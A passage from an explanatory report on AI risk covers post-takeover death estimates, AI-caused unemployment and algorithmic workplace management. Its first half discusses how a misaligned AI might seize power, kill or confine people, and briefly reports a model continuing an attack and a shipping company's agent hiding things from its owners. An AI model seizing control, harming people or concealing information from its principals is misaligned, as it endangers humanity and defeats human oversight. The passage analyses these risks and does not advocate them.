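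Soares objects, partly because he suspects that humanity's success or failure at alignment is already nearly settled. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, only about one world in 4 × 10²² would succeed, and its inhabitants could trade everything they owned for barely one star for the failed worlds. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. He would also estimate them from 200 years ago, when history could more easily have gone another way. Soares thinks the successful worlds might prefer to keep their planets for themselves, but Matolcsi intends to use part of his own share and expects that others would too.

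Critics also compare the plan to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case God exists. The wager fails if there could be many gods with different demands, and there could likewise be many simulators who reward different behaviour. A buyer might also not want living people, so an AI could scan their brains, let their bodies die and sell the scans to aliens a billion years later. Soares finds this plausible but would call it death. Greenblatt replies that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as being killed. He concedes that these bargains would work only if the AI cared about them, which isn't obvious.

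### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt used these considerations to estimate how many people would die, but warned that his notes were "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs, serving no human group, gain effectively all power by means other than honest deals with people.

His calculation begins with industrial expansion, which could kill people by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or through trade. He gives a 20% chance that this motivation would not be enough, because the AI would be too impatient to accept a delay, would be competing with other AIs, or would neglect such a minor task. The probability that people would be protected is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%.

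He then adjusts for perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would care about people much more than slightly, which would overcome most of these obstacles, and for the possibility that some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. This lowers his estimate of the chance that industry kills a large fraction of people from about 30% to about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
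|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the extinction cases |
| Killing to seize or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already killed everyone | About 25% of people die on average |
| An active wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the extinction cases |
| All causes together | About 25% | About half of all people die on average, including the extinction cases |

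Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die in the 75% of cases without extinction. That is about 26% of humanity when averaged over all cases (0.75 × 0.35), and adding the 25% from extinction brings the expected total to about half. He also counts people as dead if they are changed without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, even if their bodies survive.

The result depends heavily on the 85% figure. One reader thought an AI had at most a 10–15% chance of caring even a little about people for any of these reasons. If we use that estimate instead and leave the 20% unchanged, the protection from industrial expansion falls from about 70% to about 10%.

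In later comments, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough about people to keep them alive at about 35%. He thought there was a 75% chance that trade would give it sufficient reason to do so, provided that it cared about such bargains and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%. His optimism therefore depends more on arguments about aliens and simulations than on the AI caring about people, and those arguments are the hardest to check.

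### Why Levin expects more deaths

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts on LessWrong, Levin estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. The figure comes from a broader forecast about superintelligence. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of humanity alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

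Levin doesn't show the calculation behind the 89%, but we can reproduce it if we assume that the first two outcomes are the takeovers and that about half of humanity dies in the second. The average share of people killed in a takeover is then (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89%. On this reading, hardly any takeover leaves most people alive. The other 63% consists of worlds where people keep control or the AI is aligned well enough to do little harm. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks an AI might take over while killing almost nobody.

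They differ partly because Levin expects people to fight. If the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately, and they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin also expects defences to fail all at once. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit deaths for a while, but once they collapse, a pandemic or an invading force can kill far more people. He compares a takeover to an airliner crash. Roughly half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board, and only a few kill about half the passengers.

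The comparison with airliners is weak. A crash is over in seconds, whereas people can flee or adapt during a slower disaster. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population without killing everyone. Even if outcomes fall at the two extremes, this doesn't show which extreme is more common after a takeover.

Levin's point about resistance is stronger, because the calculation about galaxies leaves out the period when an AI is still fighting for control. Letting people live would take very little of what an AI has once it has won, but sparing them during the fight may cause it to lose. Greenblatt agrees that a weaker AI would be more likely to kill people during a takeover, because it would have trouble securing its position otherwise. But he points out that human coups often kill few people, that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI might do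 better by gathering power gradually with human allies. Others reply that coup leaders usually need people to rule over, and an AI would not.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh trade-offs as carefully as Greenblatt's argument requires. Current systems often seem irrational when they defy people, and he thinks a future one might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. The incidents of 2026 give this some support, since Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack despite evidence that its target was real. An AI that reasons so poorly about its surroundings may never work out that it could spare humanity by giving up a billionth of its wealth. But it would also be less likely to gain control of the world.

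Greenblatt and Levin agree that the difference between their figures should have little effect on what anyone does. People have ample reason to prevent a takeover whether it would kill half of humanity or nearly all of it.

### Comfort without influence

Much of the danger of an AI takeover might lie in outcomes where people survive. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) made rough starting estimates from comparisons with other kinds of events, and found that AI's expected degree of control over the world far exceeded the odds of human extinction. Freitas Groff acknowledged that the estimates involved many subjective choices.

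Nesov describes the mildest terms. He thinks that if AI development continues on its present course, humanity will probably survive and live as well as a modest amount of matter and energy allows, but permanently lose its influence over everything else. People could have excellent medicine and great personal freedom, but they could not direct their civilisation's future beyond the small share of resources the AIs had given them, or grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge.

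Nesov does not expect the AIs to mistreat people. Farm animals and conquered peoples suffered because somebody could profit from them, but a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour and so no motive to exploit it. The argument still depends on the AIs caring about people at least a little. Nesov compares this to the way humans probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely and with little effort.

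One reader objected that this outcome requires the AIs to value people within a narrow range. If they valued people slightly less, people would die out, and if they valued people slightly more, the AIs would share real power with them. The range need not be so narrow if Greenblatt is right about costs, because an AI would have to care far more about people to obey them than to spend a billionth of its wealth on them.

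Even if people survived in comfort, humanity would suffer a severe loss. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that left humanity one per cent of the galaxy, and Nesov's survivors might get a single star. The survivors might not mind, since many people today have almost no influence over the course of civilisation and still live good lives. But they would have no way to defend those lives if the AIs changed their minds.

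### Confinement and alteration

An AI that cared only very slightly about people might not preserve the Earth. Greenblatt suggests that it could destroy the oceans and the living world while keeping people in shelters. People would survive, but they would lose their homes and most other species, and they would be unable to leave the shelters. An AI that kept humans as curiosities, or to satisfy a buyer, might treat them like zoo animals, with good food and whatever surroundings suited the keeper.

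The AI could use fewer resources by scanning people's brains and running the scans as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources. Some people would welcome this, but others would regard it as being killed and replaced by a copy. The AI could also store the scans without ever running them, which would be no different from death for the people scanned unless somebody eventually ran them.

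An AI might also change people to suit itself. Developers often train AI systems to earn human approval, and an AI with a distorted version of that goal could rewire everyone's brain to make them approve of it. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely and counts it as a form of death. It would violate the 2001 standard of Friendliness, which forbids altering people against their will. Asking the survivors would not reveal the harm, because they would say they were content.

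### Suffering on a vast scale

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the possibility of suffering far greater than any in history, because it has enormous numbers of victims or lasts extremely long. The victims need not be human. If simulated minds can feel, an AI could create and copy them in huge numbers, which would multiply any mistreatment.

Nesov's argument gives a reason to think that an AI would not cause such suffering by exploiting people, but it does not cover threats. If two powerful AIs were in conflict and one of them cared about humans, the other could threaten to torture people unless its rival gave way. Greenblatt considers this kind of motive unlikely but expects that it would lead to outcomes worse than death. A sufficiently clever AI might refuse to give in to threats, which would make them pointless, but people would still suffer if the threatening AI carried out its threat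 anyway.

Suffering could also result from a distorted goal. An AI whose goal was to have humans behave in a particular way might keep them alive for that purpose, regardless of how they felt. Greenblatt thinks an AI pursuing goals it picked up in training could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than one designed to maximise suffering. He gives no separate probability for mass suffering.

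People who consider endless torment worse than extinction argue that living a terrible life is worse than losing a good one. Bostrom's calculation about future generations assumes that their lives would be worth living. If those lives would be mostly agony, the same calculation implies that survival would be worse than extinction. Someone who thinks preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happiness will reach this conclusion more readily, and may prioritize s-risks even if they are much less likely than extinction.

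One argument for putting extinction first is that living victims might still be rescued, whereas extinction is final. This argument is weaker after a takeover, because by definition nobody else would have the power to rescue them. A better reason is that extinction seems to have more possible causes, which require fewer coincidences. An AI that only seeks energy could kill everyone by accident, but it would have no reason to keep people alive in pain.

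If an AI cared slightly about people, they would be more likely to survive, but the AI would also have a reason to keep them alive on terms they would hate. A developer who only partly succeeded in making an AI care about humans could therefore leave people worse off than one who failed completely.

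## What happens to people if AI can do their work?

People could lose their livelihoods to AI even if it never took control of anything. If AI can do every kind of paid work, no wage can stay above the cost of having a machine do the same job, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Whether people would then be poor depends mainly on who owns the machines and whether those owners, or the governments that tax them, share the income. By late 2026 nothing on this scale had happened, although young Americans in some occupations were finding it harder to get hired.

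### How automation raises and lowers wages

A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it, and they have to compete for the remaining work. The machine also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and firms need more people for the tasks the machine can't do. If software drafts contracts, a law firm needs fewer people to draft them, but cheaper contracts may attract so many clients that the firm hires more lawyers to negotiate.

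Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens as machines take over nearly everything. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain difficulty, and only people can do the rest. The tasks depend on each other, like cooking and serving in a restaurant, so doing far more of one gains little without more of the other. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, total output is

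Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital (such as machines and computers), L is the amount of labour, and A measures productivity. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output. If Φ grows so large that there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, some people go back to doing those tasks. The formula then no longer applies, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns, which is A.

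The table gives the results for the simulations' starting values of one unit of labour, 4.6 units of capital and a productivity of 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.35 | 82% |
| 60% | 2.10 | 1.41 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 90% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Automation raises the wage at first because people can concentrate on the tasks only they can do. As automation continues, people crowd into fewer tasks, and the wage falls to about a third of its peak.

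Investment, by contrast, can raise wages. When machines can do 80% of tasks, doubling capital raises the wage from 0.62 to 1.67, because people become scarce again in the remaining 20%. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek points out that wages may decline if automation goes too fast, even if machines never learn to do every task. Once machines can do every task, extra capital no longer raises wages, because people are not scarce in any of them.

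Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, and then rerun the first with a resource that nobody can make more of.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
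| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but many harder ones remain | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |
| Business as usual with a fixed resource | Production also needs something like land or minerals | Peak after about 10 years, then decline |

In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year, compared with about 2% under business as usual, but wages collapse.

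### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

Suppose an AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $4. An employer who paid the bookkeeper $5 would waste a dollar, so no employer will offer more than $4. The bookkeeper may need $15 an hour to cover rent and food, but that doesn't affect what the work is worth to an employer. If the minimum wage is above $4, the bookkeeper gets no offer.

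The $4 might buy more than it does today, since AI would also make many goods cheaper. Land would be less likely to get cheaper, and companies that want it for data centres and power plants could outbid people who want it for homes and farms.

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. This principle, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Imagine an AI that costs $4 an hour and can translate 40 pages or summarise 10 court cases in that time. A person can translate one page or summarise one case in an hour. The AI could translate four pages in the time it takes to summarise a case, while the person could translate only one. By summarising cases and trading them for translations, the person can therefore get up to four translated pages for an hour's work,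 instead of the one they would get working alone.

The trade makes the person better off, as the principle implies. But the AI translates a page for 10 cents, so the person earns at most 40 cents an hour.

Soares uses the fate of horses to argue that an AI would have no economic reason to keep people. Horses too had a comparative advantage over engines, since there was always some job at which their disadvantage was smallest. But once a horse's work was worth less than its feed and pasture, owners had little reason to breed another. The comparison fits people who have only their labour to sell, but it fits less well for those who own a farm or shares, or who can vote for a government that taxes the machines' owners, since horses could do none of these things.

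### An economy that would not miss its workers

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at its present level without limiting growth. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Restrepo proves that, under these assumptions, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside the machines. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

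This seems to contradict Ricardo, since people and machines might be expected to specialise. Restrepo explains that if people kept a bottleneck to themselves, the machines' output would grow and theirs would not, and the whole economy would have to wait for them. It pays to put machines on that work too. People who do it alongside them then earn

W = A × CEU

A is now the value of one unit of computing power, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the amount of computing power needed to replace the worker at their most demanding task. The wage is above zero because computing power is scarce and a person who does the task frees some of it for other uses. People who do supplementary work earn less than this formula gives, since otherwise their jobs would be worth automating.

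Wages in this economy stop rising with output, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all present computers together about 10²¹, which would equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The long-run limit on computing may be as high as 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion brains would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

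Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would not earn less than they did before AI, though individual workers could. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so the wider economy must pay them at least that much in total to keep them.

The apparent conflict with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model comes from different starting points. Restrepo's economy has no machines before AI arrives, so its workers need only their own skill. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker without machines earns 0.5, which is also the wage after full automation. Their workers start at 1.4 because they already have machines to work with, and they lose that advantage when the machines' owners can earn as much without them. Real workers are in the same position as Korinek and Suh's. They would also need land and energy for their separate zone, and Restrepo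 acknowledges that the argument fails if such resources are scarce. He replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, but this doesn't help people who own no land.

Two responses question whether machines would take over every bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a higher cost for automating physical work and finds that labour can keep a positive share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people "will indeed be missed", because somebody has to check what the machines produce and take responsibility for it. AI may be slow to take over physical work and checking, but if machines learned to do both cheaply, neither would protect wages.

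If computing power is the main constraint on automation, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually as workers move from one task to another. If algorithms are the constraint, a discovery can make the last of a worker's tasks cheap to automate, and their wage drops at once.

### What AI can do and what has happened to jobs

AI has quickly become much better at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

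The American labour market has changed far less. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year, while prices rose 3.7%. One economist took the report as a sign that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. These figures don't measure how much AI contributed.

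*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, since it relies on the reasons employers give. In June, Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

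Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI also created work over the same period. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished and do little for an unemployed graphic designer. Goldman found that displaced workers aged 35 and over fare worst, with job searches about five weeks longer, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

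The strongest evidence of an effect concerns people who were never hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rose by about 10% in the other occupations. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025.

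Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do whole tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, rather than AI, for the fall in entry-level hiring, while others blamed remote work or overhiring by technology firms. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms.

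A harder objection to answer is that graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Without adjustment, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. But AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that degrees teach, so adjusting for graduate share may also remove part of AI's real effect.

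Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found the same in *Looking for the Ladder*, though they welcome the attention to these workers. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. The gap has kept growing, but nobody has yet shown how much of it AI caused.

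A high score on the Remote Labor Index has not produced mass unemployment, partly because a job involves more than completing projects with clear instructions. Somebody has to find out what the client wants, notice mistakes and deal with colleagues. If an agent fails on more than half of its projects, somebody also has to check them all. And only a quarter of American workplaces used AI at all in the latest survey Goldman cites.

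A healthy labour market in 2026 is weak evidence about what comes later. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise while machines take over the first half of all tasks and fall only when the machines approach the rest, so current conditions fit both the scenario in which wages rise indefinitely and the ones in which they collapse.

### Is mass unemployment a step towards extinction?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called superhuman intelligence a threat to humanity's existence. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have had in mind "the effect on jobs". People online mocked the remark, but Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, thinks job loss and the threat to human existence may be more closely related than they sound. If people did hardly any of the work, they would have little influence over what the economy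 produces, and the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep them alive. Whittlestone says this assumes that AI will do most valuable work and that people won't keep high-level control over it, and considers both assumptions debatable but reasonable.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) lists economic displacement among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely, because people who aren't needed as workers have less bargaining power to oppose a dangerous use of AI.

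Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026) that unemployment and extinction both come from the presence of more capable agents with different goals. People get what they want by earning wages, investing, forming alliances and persuading others. A machine that outcompetes them at work would probably outcompete them at the rest too, so they would lose all these forms of influence together. Grace concedes that losing only jobs would be a huge upheaval but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. AI could also cause unemployment without extinction if it cared about people in the right way, or extinction without unemployment if it simply killed everyone.

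The main reply is that people can live without wages if they own assets or if others support them, as retired people already do. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income out of the gains from AI, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns. Either would be affordable. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the economy grows by 18% a year once wages have collapsed. After 20 years of growth at that rate, a tenth of annual output would be worth more than two and a half times the economy's entire annual output at the start.

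Even if a basic income were affordable overall, it would still be unclear who would pay for it. A country with no data centres could not tax them, so its unemployed would depend on foreign governments or companies. Whittlestone also points out that a basic income gives people money but not power. Workers can stop a factory by going on strike, but people who live on state payments have nothing similar to withhold, which also weakens their political position.

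Property protects its owner only while somebody enforces the law. A family with a farm or shares in a computing company can survive even if no one will hire them, as long as AI systems respect property. If a powerful AI takes what it wants, the family is in danger because of the AI's goals, and a job would do little to protect them.

Grace is right that the two risks can have a common cause, but one does not automatically lead to the other. Mass unemployment would kill people only if they could not live off their own property and neither their governments nor the machines' owners supported them. It could still make that outcome more likely, because those in power would lose less by neglecting people whose work they no longer needed.

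### Work and purpose

Money would not replace everything that people get from a job. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, and this gives people the sense that others would miss them. In an economy that ran on computing power, their work would make no appreciable difference to living standards. Yampolskiy calls this loss of purpose "ikigai risk".

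Many philosophers find this worry exaggerated. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, says they usually reply that people can find meaning outside work. Mark Coeckelbergh observes that if jobs were all that mattered, we should smoke more and become more obese, since illness creates work for doctors. John Danaher argues that people can achieve excellence, community and status through hobbies and voluntary work, and that most paid work is bad for them, so automation would free them to do something better.

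Scripter accepts that there are other sources of meaning but denies that they make up for the loss. What gives a person's life meaning depends on their history. For example, a court interpreter of 55 might have spent thirty years learning legal language in two countries, and all her friends might work at the courthouse. If a machine could do her work in seconds, she could take up gardening and come to love it. But people would no longer rely on her skill, and gardening would not give those thirty years the same point. If she had been able to keep working until she retired a few years later, she could have looked back on a finished career.

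Scripter is mainly concerned with a period of transition, when many people have lost their work but others still have theirs and society still judges people by their jobs. Its argument applies less to children who grow up in a world without paid work, because they would not have built their identities around it. They would face the question of whether anything else they do feels worthwhile if a machine can do that better too. Chess players still enjoy the game although computers have beaten the best of them for decades, which suggests that being outperformed need not spoil an activity. But people don't play chess because others need them to, and being needed was part of what the interpreter lost.

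### Displacement by an obedient AI

AI can displace workers without having goals of its own. The system that replaces the bookkeeper for $4 an hour does exactly what its owner asks. This obedience is part of why firms would want it, since they would hesitate to hand their accounts to an agent that might hide things from them, as the shipping company's agent did. Better alignment could therefore speed up displacement. A reliable system also needs less checking, so better alignment would threaten the job of checking machines' work, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* expects to remain for people.

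On the strict reading, such an AI is not unfriendly. The employer need not wish the bookkeeper any harm either, and may replace her only because competitors have already replaced theirs. Displacement is therefore mostly a structural risk, like the falling wages of the couriers in the earlier example. The answer is less stable on the broad reading, because the expected harm depends on what happens to the income. With the same software, the bookkeeper could end up destitute in one country and comfortably retired in another.

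Even a Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense might leave people without a purpose. They would still be fed and free to work, but everyone would know that the AI could do their work better. A society could reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do every job. Such jobs would do less for the self-respect of a judge who knew that a machine's verdicts were fairer.

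## How could people lose control of their workplaces?

People who keep their jobs can still lose control over how they do them. Workers lose control when software assigns their tasks, sets their pace and determines whether they are fired. Managers also lose it when AI agents produce more work than anyone can check.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control always belongs to a particular person or group, so a company can gain control of its deliveries while its couriers lose control of their working day. People can also lose control without an AI gaining it. If nobody at a bank still understands its payment software, the managers have lost some control of the bank, even though the software has no goals for it.

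### A courier's day

Under algorithmic management, software can handle every stage of supervision, from assigning work to dismissing the worker. A meal-delivery app, for example, offers a courier an order with a price and an expected delivery time. If the software estimates that time from past deliveries, and other couriers have been running red lights, the estimate won't allow her enough time to stop at them. Her phone reports her position while she rides, but not ice on the road unless somebody has designed it to.

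The customer then rates her, perhaps badly because the restaurant was slow, and a low rating may affect which jobs she gets. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

Suppose the app also gives her a reliability score, the share of booked shifts she works, and lets couriers with high scores choose their shifts first. She books 20 shifts and misses two because she has flu, so she scores 90%. A courier who skipped two of 20 shifts to watch football gets the same score. The score is a proxy goal that measures attendance but not the reasons for absence. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo over a system with this flaw. Simet and Bacciarelli write that it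 reduced couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were sick or on strike.

At the last stage, the software can end her access to work. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions and dismissals between 2018 and 2022. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could permanently lose their accounts. The authority found that Uber had not properly informed drivers or given them adequate human review. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

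Human review matters because even fairly accurate software can dismiss more innocent workers than guilty ones. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 drivers cheat, and its fraud detector catches 90% of cheats but also flags 2% of honest drivers. It will flag 900 cheats and 1,980 honest drivers, so more than two-thirds of those flagged are innocent. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. Workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, so the share among all platform workers could be lower.

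### How common these tools are, and what they do to workers

Software of this kind has spread beyond delivery apps. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of the American managers said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

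These figures use a broad definition. The OECD asked about 15 uses, and even a program that only draws up the weekly rota counts, whether or not it involves AI. Tools that affect workers more seriously are less common outside the United States. In the four European countries, 69% of managers reported tools that give instructions, but only 35% reported tools that evaluate performance. Across all six countries, 14% reported tools that sanction poor performance.

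Workers often don't know whether their employer uses algorithmic management tools, and a courier can't challenge a score she has never heard of. *Algorithmic Management* (Holubová, 2022) reports a survey of 1,395 people in which a third knew of such tools at their workplace, a third believed there were none, and the rest did not know.

In the OECD's survey, 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. Workers may benefit too, if software is more consistent than a supervisor who gives friends the best shifts. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, whereas managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase. The survey did not ask the workers whom the tools monitor, but even among managers who used the tools, nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. About 28% said it was unclear who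 was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% thought it did not adequately protect workers' health.

There is less evidence about how the tools affect workers than about how many firms use them. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) found that most applications assist human managers rather than replace them, but that they often make work more intense. Having a human manager in charge therefore doesn't ensure a bearable pace, especially if the manager's own targets depend on how fast people work.

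In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee published an investigation of Amazon, which tracks how fast its warehouse workers complete tasks. The investigators reported that an internal Amazon study had linked the pace of work to injuries, and that the company had rejected changes that might have slowed the work. Amazon disputed the report and said the internal analysis was flawed. If the investigators were right, safety was missing from the target at first because nobody had measured how the pace affected injuries, and later because managers had decided not to slow the work.

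*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) treats such effects as a safety problem and argues that the disruption of human agency and economic dignity at work may be the greatest immediate risk from AI. The paper offers little evidence for ranking this risk first, and most of its examples concern job loss. But its argument does reveal a gap in the usual tests of AI models. These tests check for harmful answers and dangerous abilities, so a scheduling program could pass them all and still exhaust the people it schedules.

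### What the law requires

European data protection law already restricts the use of software alone to make decisions that seriously affect people. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this law in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber said its staff had reviewed the dismissals of drivers for suspected fraud, but the court found Uber had not shown that the staff's role was more than symbolic. It also ordered both companies to tell drivers more about the automated systems that affected their work and pay. The rulings established that a company can't avoid the restriction merely by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes.

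The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who work through apps. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The directive also regulates each stage of the courier's day:

- **Monitoring:** Platforms may not process data on her emotional state or private conversations, collect data while she is off work, or try to predict whether she will join a union or strike.
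- **Assignment and rating:** Platforms must tell her which main factors their automated decisions use, how much weight each one has, and how her own behaviour affects the result. They may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on her or endanger her health.
- **Suspension and dismissal:** A human being must make the decision, and she must receive written reasons by the day it takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

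Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee the software, give them the authority to override it, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. These rules address the weakness the Amsterdam court found. A reviewer who has eight hours to deal with 600 proposed suspensions has 48 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them.

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some other countries will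 weaken their existing labour laws. Until a country writes the directive into law, a courier there generally can't rely on it against a private company.

The directive also doesn't cover warehouse workers at ordinary retailers, although those retailers may use very similar software. The European Commission's president has called for a broader initiative on algorithmic management.

The OECD describes American regulation as a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules. Since 2022, for example, California has barred warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet. In October 2025 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Newsom objected that it would have imposed notification duties on businesses using even harmless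 tools.

### When output outruns review

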